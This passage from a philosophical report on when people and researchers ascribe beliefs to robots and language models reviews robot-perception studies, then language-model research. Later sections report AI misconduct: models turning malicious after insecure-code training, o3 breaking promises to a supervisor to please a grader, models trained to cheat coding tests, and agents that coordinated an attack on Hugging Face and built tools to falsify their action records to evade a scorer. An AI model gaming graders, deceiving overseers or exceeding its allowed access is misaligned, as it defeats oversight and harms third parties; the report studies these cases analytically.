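People are even more inclined to describe robots this way, since some robots have faces and respond to people. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, complain that researchers often confuse four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people believe they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing these states helps people predict what robots will do. What people believe needs separate study because it may differ from what they say. Thellman and Ziemke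 cite research in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms but, when asked directly, denied that it had a mind.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, introduced a questionnaire, now called the InStance Test, about a humanoid robot named iCub. Each of its 34 items has three photographs of iCub in an everyday scene and a slider with a sentence at each end. In one scene, a person playing cards with iCub looks away, and iCub leans towards that person's cards and then sits back. One sentence describes iCub as trying to cheat, and the other as briefly losing its balance. People move the slider towards the description they find more plausible, on a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

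The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, so they leaned slightly towards mechanical descriptions. But the averages for single scenes ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it.

People also seem to use mental descriptions more readily when they see a robot with someone. The 11 scenes in which iCub appears with one person have an average score of about 54, while the 21 that the researchers classed as showing nobody else average about 35. The two scenes with two people average only 29. But each scene has its own pair of sentences, so the wording may account for the difference.

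The contrast between the mental and mechanical sentences is less clear than the slider suggests. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences, without the pictures, from 0 for totally mechanical to 10 for totally mental. The mental sentences averaged 8.2 and the mechanical ones 4.3, which is close to the middle of the scale. The researchers rewrote 15 of the pairs. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, the philosopher Edoardo Datteri (2026) explains why the mechanical sentences are hard to write. One of them describes iCub as tracking a girl's hand movements, but tracking something arguably means having an internal representation of it.

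*The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which presents a later version of the questionnaire, acknowledges that putting mechanical and mental reasoning at opposite ends of a scale is an assumption. MacKay would have rejected that assumption, since he thought both kinds of description could be true of the same thing. Someone who agrees with him cannot express this view clearly with the slider, because the middle could also mean "neither" or "I don't know".

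### Predictable and unpredictable behaviour

If the first condition from British cybernetics explains why people start to use mental terms, people should use those terms more for systems they cannot work out. Some experiments support a related claim about unpredictability. In 2010 Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that people ascribed more of a mind to gadgets described as unpredictable.

In a 2007 experiment that Datteri describes, Kazunori Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to people and asked which they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. People favoured the intentional stance more when the chair reacted to events than when it moved in a regular cycle. A chair that reacts is both harder to predict and more responsive than one that repeats itself, so the result does not show which difference mattered.

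In *I Am Looking for Your Mind* (2021), Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues varied how predictably the robot iCub moved while people only watched it. They analysed results from 34 people, who each saw iCub apparently playing solitaire on a laptop and sometimes turning towards videos on a second screen. In one session iCub reproduced a real person's varied eye and neck movements, and in the other it repeated a single pattern. After each session, the participants answered half of the questionnaire. The average score was 43.44 after the varied movements and 43.80 after the repeated ones, so the difference in behaviour had no overall effect.

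The researchers then reduced each answer to a choice between "mental" and "mechanical", and examined only the 21 people whose overall scores leaned clearly one way. These people chose mental descriptions more often after the varied movements. This is weak evidence, because the researchers selected the 21 by their scores on the same questionnaire and the whole group's average scores did not show the effect.

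Unpredictable movements do not make a robot underspecified either. People watching iCub knew that what varied was the angles of its eyes and neck, even if they could not predict its next glance. Someone watching a roulette wheel likewise knows the possible outcomes but not which will come next.

Random behaviour seems to do little to make people see a mind. In 2012 Thierry Chaminade and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played rock, paper, scissors against a person, a humanoid robot that they believed had a strategy, and an opponent that they believed played at random. Datteri reports that some brain regions responded only to the person. Others responded most to the person, less to the robot and least to the random opponent. No play is harder to predict than random play, so unpredictability alone cannot explain the stronger response to the robot. But we cannot tell from brain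 activity which mental states, if any, the players ascribed to the robot.

Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, looked for more specific features of behaviour that lead people to see a "self" in a robot. In each of five experiments, people watched short videos of two robots that did not look human, only one of which showed a certain feature. The features were having an effect on the surroundings, reaching a goal by different means, acting efficiently, learning from experience, and adjusting to the situation. To measure how much of a self people ascribed to each robot, the researchers asked them about its mind, lifelikeness and intelligence.

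Any one of the features was enough to raise the scores. People also credited the robot with other characteristics for which the videos gave no direct evidence. Pask required a system to learn from interacting with a participant, and Bennett thought that explanations in mental terms should unify different ways of reaching a goal. These experiments suggest that ordinary people respond to similar features. But the participants only watched, and a robot that acts efficiently is, if anything, easier to predict than an inefficient one. So people can start to ascribe mental states to an artefact when neither of the two conditions holds.

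### Watching a robot and dealing with one

Interacting with a robot may still make people more willing to describe it in mental terms. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people answered the questionnaire, watched films beside iCub, and answered it again. For one group, iCub greeted them, made eye contact, and reacted to the films, for example by laughing at a funny scene. For the other group, iCub calibrated its motors, made no eye contact, and responded to the films with beeps. Scores rose in the first group and did not change in the second. The result was the same in Italy and Singapore.

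This experiment comes close to testing the second condition, because one group interacted with the robot and the other sat beside it. But the greeting, the eye contact and the emotional reactions all changed together. Well-timed laughter might have raised scores even among people who only watched iCub through a window.

A hidden operator also controlled the robot's greeting, an arrangement that researchers call Wizard of Oz, so participants who felt that someone was responding to them were partly right. The robot seemed sociable partly because a person was controlling it, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to calculate because it picked up signals from people.

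A robot in the same room can affect people in ways that a picture of it does not. People usually respond faster to an object if a face has just looked towards it. In studies that Marchesi and De Tommaso's team summarise, this effect was stronger when the physical iCub robot had first made eye contact, but eye contact from iCub's face on a screen did not strengthen it. But these studies measured attention, and a robot may direct someone's attention without leading them to ascribe any mental state to it.

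The way a robot interacts also affects the mental states people ascribe to it. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) compared two groups, 34 people in all, who talked with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The group for which NAO expressed empathy gave it higher scores for thoughts (25.5 against 21.5) and emotions (20.0 against 15.1). The paper also reports a significant difference for intentions (21.9 against 19.3), but about a quarter of the time, chance alone would produce a test statistic at least as large as the one it gives.

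The empathetic NAO said things such as "I've felt frustrated", so people who then ascribed emotions to it may only have been repeating its description of itself. The machine that repeats "I feel toothache" raises the same problem, though some of NAO's listeners seem to have been more willing to accept what it said.

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of taking part or of underspecification, and none varies both. To study the effect of taking part, researchers could have one person play a game with a robot and have a second robot repeat the same movements in front of someone who only watches. Both people would see identical behaviour, but only the first would have influenced it. Pask's comparison of two observers of his metal threads needed a similar control. To study underspecification, researchers could explain the robot's workings to half the players and half the watchers and see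 whether those people used fewer mental terms.

### Saying, assuming and believing

Researchers in this field often hold that people can ascribe mental states to a robot without believing that it has any. Thellman and Ziemke give the example of Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks who have stolen his popcorn. We say he chases them because he is angry, although we know that a cartoon character has no mental states.

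In 2025 Datteri objected that this depends on what "ascribe" means. Someone can say that a robot believes something without thinking that it does. They can also assume that it does to make a prediction, as a mathematician assumes a premise to see what follows. But if ascribing a belief to a robot means thinking that the robot has it, then anyone who ascribes the belief is committed to its existence.

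Suppose John says, "The robot believes that this is an apple." Datteri distinguishes several views that might lie behind the remark.

| John's view | What he thinks about the robot |
|---|---|
| Realist | It really has this belief |
| Reductionist | It has no beliefs, but its object detector has produced the result "apple" |
| Fictionalist | It has this belief only in a story that John is making up with a child |
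| Agnostic | John has no opinion, but assumes the belief to predict what the robot will do |

John might move the slider to the same place whichever of these views he holds. Datteri thinks this rarely matters for the purposes researchers have used the questionnaire to serve. It does matter to the question of whether machines think, since only the realist claims that the robot literally has a belief. If most people who choose mental descriptions are reductionists or fictionalists, a high average score does not even show that people believe robots have minds.

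### What people expect a robot to do next

Thellman and Ziemke wanted researchers to measure people's predictions, because without these measurements researchers cannot tell whether mental terms are useful. They recommended the false-belief task, which psychologists developed to study children. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief predicts that she will look in the basket.

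Someone could adapt the task for a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot has recorded that its charger is in the kitchen, but its owner moves the charger to the hall while the robot is switched off. A person who expects the robot to go to the kitchen is relying on the robot's information rather than their own. If the charger had stayed in the kitchen, the same prediction would be much weaker evidence of this, because the person might have been thinking only of where the charger was.

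People could find it harder to judge what a robot can perceive than what another person can. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with one robot that can detect things behind walls and another that cannot see through glass. They suggest that people would start from what they can see themselves and then adjust for each robot, which would take effort and lead to mistakes.

However, a false-belief task tests the person making the prediction, not the robot. Someone may correctly expect the vacuum cleaner to go to the kitchen because "its map is out of date", without ascribing a belief to it. Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, suggest that ordinary people may occasionally reason this way, but leave it to experiments to establish whether they do. Their example is a smart speaker that plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna" when its owner has asked for Rihanna's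 "Umbrella". The owner may suppose that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song, or that one part of the system transcribed his request incorrectly and another part searched for the resulting text. Larghi and Datteri count the second explanation as mental too because it involves representations, although it mentions no beliefs or desires.

Datteri (2026) criticises the questionnaires for covering only half of the intentional stance. Dennett's observer also assumes that the system is rational, and an observer cannot predict anything from beliefs and desires without some assumption about how they lead to action. Suppose two people agree that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that the charger is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most sensible, and the other expects it to follow a fixed rule and turn towards the room where it believes the charger is. They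 make the same prediction while the kitchen door is open. If somebody shuts the door, the first may expect the robot to look for another way in, while the second expects it to keep bumping into the door.

People can treat a system as rational without ascribing mental states to it. They may say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a certain temperature range, and that it does so efficiently, without thinking that it desires anything.

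The criticism is fair for an item that offers the description "iCub likes round objects", because we cannot predict how iCub will act from what it likes. It is less convincing for the card game. Looking at an opponent's cards is a sensible way to cheat, so people who choose the description that iCub is cheating presumably see its movement as a means to an end.

Datteri suggests adapting a 1995 study of one-year-old infants by György Gergely and colleagues. One group saw a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach its goal. Another group saw the same curve, but the obstacle was not in the way. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curve than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They seemed to expect the ball to take the most sensible path available. An experimenter could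 similarly ask adults to predict a robot's path.

### Robots as depictions

The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer proposed in 2023 that people understand social robots as depictions of agents, as they do puppets, statues and characters in a play. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think about the marble, the carved figure, or the young man who is going to fight Goliath. Similarly, someone dealing with a robot can attend to the machine or to the character it depicts. This would explain why a person may politely say goodbye to the character, then switch off the machine and put it in a cupboard.

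The journal published 29 commentaries on the proposal. Some argued that our general tendency to see human qualities in things explains how we treat robots without the idea of depiction. Others held that people treat something that moves and talks as a real social agent. If young children do not yet know that the robot is only a machine, they have no reason to regard the character as a depiction, which is a difficulty for Clark and Fischer.

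Another reply was that people may hold a robot itself responsible when it does something that neither its user nor its programmer could have predicted, whereas nobody blames a puppet for what it does on stage. On this view, unpredictability affects how people treat robots, even though it had no overall effect on the questionnaire scores of those who watched iCub play solitaire.

Clark and Fischer's proposal suits an adult who plays along with a robot at an exhibition, but it seems unnecessary for someone who moves a chair out of the way and says that the vacuum cleaner wants to get to the kitchen. Even where the proposal is right, it does not show that robots have no minds, since something can depict a thinker and also think, as an actor playing Hamlet does.

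### Why ascriptions can change while the robot stays the same

Experiments can show which features of a robot lead people to ascribe mental states to it, and prediction tasks can show whether doing so helps people predict its behaviour. Neither result shows that the ascriptions are true, because researchers can change what people ascribe without changing the robot. In an experiment published in 2012, Eva Wiese and colleagues showed people a robotic face whose eyes turned to one side, and told them either that a human controlled it or that an algorithm did. Datteri reports that people's attention followed the robot's gaze more strongly when they believed a human controlled it, although the face was the same.

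Widespread agreement that a robot is sentient would not show that it is, since nearly everyone described Heider and Simmel's moving shapes as alive. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* therefore recommends assessing whether a system is sentient separately from how people experience it.

Mölder's ascription theory holds that having a mental state consists in the state's being properly ascribable, so evidence about what people ascribe could bear on which mental states a robot has. But a proper ascription must also survive further evidence, and people who answer the questionnaire have seen only three photographs. The researchers made up all the scenes and digitally edited the pictures in ten of them. Anyone who learned that the card game was staged would presumably take back the remark about cheating. On Mölder's theory, then, iCub was never trying to cheat, however many people moved the slider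 that way.

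## Language models

Someone who wonders what a language model believes can ask it another question, and the answer will usually take account of the conversation so far, whereas people who judged iCub from photographs could not ask it whether it had meant to cheat. MacKay died in 1987 and Pask in 1996. None of the researchers discussed below tests language models against their conditions, so where this section does, the application is the report's own.

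### Every number is available

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another combines it with what the list already holds. The model uses the last token's final list to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers that stay the same throughout, and developers set them by training. The activations are the numbers that the weights produce from a particular text.

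Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every activation, and the same text will give the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding errors. Chance affects only the program's choice of token, much as chance determined which key MacKay's word-printer would strike. Observers can therefore obtain a complete description of the model's state, which nobody can do for a brain.

The description doesn't show which patterns among the numbers matter. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work inside, look for these patterns. Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that many are directions, meaning particular combinations of the numbers in a list. For example, one direction may correspond to the basketball player Michael Jordan and another to malice.

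Observers can easily overlook a direction that matters. Jan Betley was training a model to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment when he happened to ask about its values, and it described itself as misaligned. He and his colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give violent and deceptive advice on other subjects. A version they trained on secure code did not. Someone predicting the effects of this training would have measured the quality of the code, and would have had no reason to ask the model whom it would invite to dinner. (In a similar experiment, the answer was Hitler.)

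Several teams soon traced the change to the direction for malice. Adding more of it to the activations made models malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice. The models had at first looked like badly specified systems in Pask's sense because the observers, like Ben, lacked a variable. Once they found it, they could predict and control the change.

### Parts that do more than one job

Pask's condition eight led him to require that no part of a system have a fixed function. Language models may seem to meet this requirement, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Some directions also appear to change their function. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. When the model answers as its usual helpful assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and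 weakly active for a phishing email. When the model takes on a malicious persona, the direction becomes strongly active for the phishing email. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction that marks claims as true or false similarly depends on the persona.

However, the description "how much the current character likes the task" covers both of Gilg's cases. An observer who records only this direction cannot tell what a high value means. Recording the persona as well solves this, like giving Ben the second gauge. Pask's elephant trainer was worse off because no rule combined the effects of buns and pats.

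Describing the personas may not require a long list of variables either. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and looked for the directions along which the activations for these roles differed most. Although the activations for each role are a list of thousands of numbers, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in Gemma 2, eight in Qwen 3 and 19 in Llama 3.3. The most important direction, which separates roles such as librarian from roles such as demon, was nearly the same in all three models. The next direction separated groups from individuals in Qwen and Llama, but informal roles from systematic ones in Gemma. Researchers therefore still lack a list of variables that works for every model, and much of the variation remains unexplained.

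This evidence suggests that the system has fixed functions which researchers are gradually identifying. Training comes closer to what Pask had in mind. Developers reward good answers without specifying what each weight should do, much as Pask raised the current without deciding where the threads should grow, and parts of the model develop functions that nobody assigned. When training stops, the weights stop changing. If thinking required parts without fixed functions, a model might think during training and stop afterwards, which is as odd as saying that an animal loses a concept when it masters a task.

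### What a conversation changes

Suppose someone tells a model that they are vegetarian and, ten messages later, asks for a recipe. The model leaves out the bacon because attention can still use the earlier message. The model stores numbers for each token that it can use when processing later tokens, and these accumulate during the conversation. The weights usually stay the same. If the person starts a new conversation, the model may well suggest bacon, unless the company's software has saved a note and added it to the new conversation's text.

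Pask required that interacting with a system change how it responds afterwards. A language model fails this requirement, as a piano does, if the system is the set of weights, but meets it for as long as a conversation lasts if the system is the running conversation. Pask's wording allows either choice. His reason for the requirement favours the running conversation, because the participant and the conversation affect each other.

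Philosophers have reached the same choice by asking what a language model's mental states would belong to, if it had any. The table lists the main candidates.

| What the ascription is about | Does a conversation change it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Usually not | They produce very different behaviour in different conversations |
| The hardware | Yes, temporarily | One conversation may move between machines, and one machine may handle many conversations |
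| One model running in one conversation | Yes | Its character may change suddenly |
| The whole conversation, whichever models run it | Yes | A new model does not take over the old one's internal state |
| The character | Only if each conversation has its own | The same character may appear in many conversations |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours the whole conversation, which he calls a thread, as the thing we talk to. Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate that lasts from one step of the calculation to the next. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion.

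Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention passes much more information between the steps. When Llama 3 70B predicts what follows token 101, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, or about 8.2 million numbers in all. Some of this information seems to work like a plan. When Anthropic's Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ...", a pattern for "rabbit" became active before Claude had produced any of the new line. That pattern then steered the choice of words towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

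This shows that more than text passes between the steps. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that when a conversation moves to another server, the stored numbers usually don't move with it. The same model on the new server rebuilds them almost exactly from the transcript. So the transcript and the weights, the two things Birch mentions, are enough to determine these numbers. Birch could therefore say that the numbers add nothing independent of those two things. Even so, a plan that can be rebuilt from a record may still be a plan while it guides what happens.

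If a different model takes over after "His hunger", it may form another plan and end the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models in this way would contain two successive minds, if it contained any. This seems more accurate than describing the conversation as a single thread with one mind, because the new model receives the words but not the plan that produced them.

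### One belief behind sixteen answers

A language model's answers might depend so much on the wording of a question that it makes no sense to speak of one belief behind them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three fields. The cases concerned whether patients should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. The models answered 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

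The researchers presented some decisions in three equivalent ways. For example, they could offer the model a bet that gains two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one if not. If the probability that the player is the werewolf is p, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so the bet is worth taking when p is above one third. They could instead tell the model to accuse the player whenever p is above one third, or say that missing the werewolf is twice as bad as a false accusation. A model that acts on one belief, and chooses only by the expected result, should make the same choice each time. The strongest model tested this way nearly did, but weaker ones often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

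The predictions for the most capable models in the study ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Rules that Smolin and Wilder fitted in two of the fields also predicted decisions well in the third. This counts against the idea that a capable model's answers depend only on the wording of each question.

It does not show that the models have beliefs. A bank may use a formula to turn a customer's history into a single score, then use that score to decide whether to offer a loan, how large to make it and what interest to charge. The score predicts all three decisions, but few of us would say that the formula believes the customer will repay. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

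They also asked whether these apparent beliefs belong to the weights or to the conversation. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which attempt came before. Answers that followed one attempt still helped somewhat to predict those that followed another. So the weights make some beliefs likely, and a particular conversation can change them.

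### Changing a belief to see what follows

Researchers also use mental terms to find out what a model is trying to do. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that tries to get a high score behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two aims by changing what models believe about the grader.

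The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, because if they had simply told it what the grader rewards, it might have disbelieved them or treated the statement as a test. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing a task whatever the consequences, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse.

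Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its training, without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
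|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether the later model had only become more responsive to anyone's wishes, the researchers set four authorities (the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) against one another in pairs on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over each of the others, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little.

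The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, the original gpt-oss-120b used a coding style 33 percentage points more often when the documents said the grader preferred it. For the version trained to cheat, the difference was 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

An earlier version of the method described one authority at a time, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law preferred a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Changing one belief had affected others, as it would in a person. The researchers therefore had to describe two authorities with opposite preferences.

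This is close to McCarthy's test of whether an action is deliberate, but with a belief changed instead of an intention. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have had other effects, and that "the grader" in their documents may not match any concept the model uses. Both sets of documents made the early model break fewer promises than before, possibly by drawing attention to honesty in general. The individual percentages are therefore less informative than the much larger difference at the later stage. All the o3 evidence comes from a single training run.

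With the description "it does what it believes the grader rewards", the researchers could predict changes in the model's behaviour more easily than from its weights. They gathered this evidence largely as external observers and avoided telling the model what they were looking for. So mental terms can be useful for describing a language model even when the second condition does not hold.

### Why the agents attacked

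Mental terms can also help explain an incident after it happens. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could exploit flaws in programs. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research read the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to know how the program that scored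 the test worked.

The investigators had an AI model classify why 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour had done so, allowing several reasons per agent. The model classified 97 agents as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wishing to help other agents. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not check these classifications in detail, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

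A false belief held by the agents better supports METR's explanation. To pass the test, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into a program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. They could have submitted them and passed, but they reasoned that the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, yet the agents spent days looking for ways to get past it and built tools for falsifying their records.

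Someone who knew what the agents believed about the scorer could have predicted what they did, while someone who knew only how it really worked would have expected them to submit the flags and stop. The false-belief task is designed to provide the same kind of evidence about the person making the prediction, but here the evidence is about the agents. Their written reasoning may not always reveal what drives their behaviour, but here their actions agreed with it.

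Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to gain information for the others, which might suggest that they had an interest of their own in helping. One agent still had a very large budget and worried that it would be throwing away its chance. After others urged it on, it decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought the scorer would reject it anyway, so by its own estimate it was giving up little. Its decision is therefore weak evidence that it cared about the others, although it had more to lose than an agent that had nearly finished.

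The group of agents comes closer to Pask's idea of an underspecified system than a single model does. In a few days, the agents developed mailboxes, rules for sharing equipment and a way of signing messages. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record showed that it had seen its flag too early, and being poisoned affected which risks the agent would accept. A list of the relevant variables written before the first message would not have included "poisoned", just as the first description of Pask's dish left out street noise. But we can explain what one agent did by its belief about the scorer without any of this.

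### Beliefs or roles

These explanations have been successful, but they have not settled whether the models have beliefs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about the models to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and thought. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "inflationists" for those who think at least some everyday mental descriptions of the models are warranted, and "deflationists" for their opponents.

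One inflationist argument, from Dennett, is that a system has beliefs if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The false belief about the scorer is a good example, because it explains many different actions that no single instruction covers. The bank's credit formula is a fair objection to relying on prediction alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also examines whether the models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act. This more demanding test would help to distinguish a believer from a system that merely gives the same answers.

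The best opposing argument is that a language model only plays roles. It learned from text by many kinds of people, so it can continue a conversation as a doctor, a villain or a conspiracy theorist. If even the direction for truth changes with the persona, it is hard to say what the model itself believes. In reply, Beckmann and Butlin point to evidence that later training makes one role, the helpful assistant, much more stable than the others. They therefore suggest that the mind, if there is one, may be this character, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. A stable role could still be only a role, as when an actor plays the same detective for thirty years. But the actor also has beliefs of his own, which guide what he does after the performance. Nobody has shown that a language model has such beliefs behind its roles, so the comparison does not show that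 the character's beliefs are a pretence.

Birch thinks that users project the character onto the model's words, much as Fiona attributed fear to her golf club. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues instead that the character can be a real pattern, since its mental states may belong to the shortest description that predicts the conversation well. This is a good answer to the comparison with Fiona. Her golf club behaves the same whatever she says about its fears, whereas several people reading the same conversation could predict the character's next reply from its beliefs. Yet the beliefs of a character in a novel may also belong to the shortest good description of what the character does, and that character has no mind. The character in a conversation at least responds to new questions, so its beliefs are useful for much more than summarising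 a finished text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If waves left marks in the sand that spelled "help", nobody would have asked for help. Claude's plan to reach "rabbit" partly answers this argument, since it formed before Claude wrote the line, guided the words and brought about the ending. Beckmann and Butlin think that it therefore played the essential role of an intention. But someone who copies a sentence in a language they cannot read also intends to write particular words, without meaning anything by them. So the example makes it more plausible that models have intentions, but it doesn't show that they have the kind that gives words meaning.

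Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by attributing "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models, which lets researchers describe how a model behaves without first deciding whether its beliefs are real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. The objection holds for anyone asking whether models really have beliefs, but someone who only needs to predict what a model will do can leave that question open.

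### A separate stance for AI

In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Anna Strasser and Michael Wilby argue that the intentional stance credits social robots and other learning systems with too much, while the design stance credits them with too little. They propose a new "AI-stance", which treats a system as fully rational about means but unable to choose, compare or reconsider ends. A navigation system, for example, may find a much better route to the airport than the driver would, but it cannot judge whether the driver should go.

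Strasser and Wilby recommend the stance only towards a system that someone is interacting with socially, so the stance includes something like the second condition. It also lets them say that a machine can contribute to a joint action without sharing moral responsibility for it as an adult would. This is an advantage because people often work with artefacts that seem to be more than tools but would be pointless to blame.

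The agents in METR's investigation fit the stance badly. Agents that were fully rational about means would not have joined the attack so readily, since they often had no clear idea how it would help them. They also made confident predictions from very little evidence about when their computers would reset, and were wrong. Some agents compared their own success with the good of the group and chose the group. Even if training gave them both goals, weighing one against the other can still count as reasoning about ends, as it does for people, who get many of their goals from their upbringing.

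A defender could keep the stance for simpler systems, such as the navigation system, whose goal the user sets. For language models, we would do better to ask how well each one reasons about means and whether it ever reconsiders its goals, because the answers can vary by model and task.
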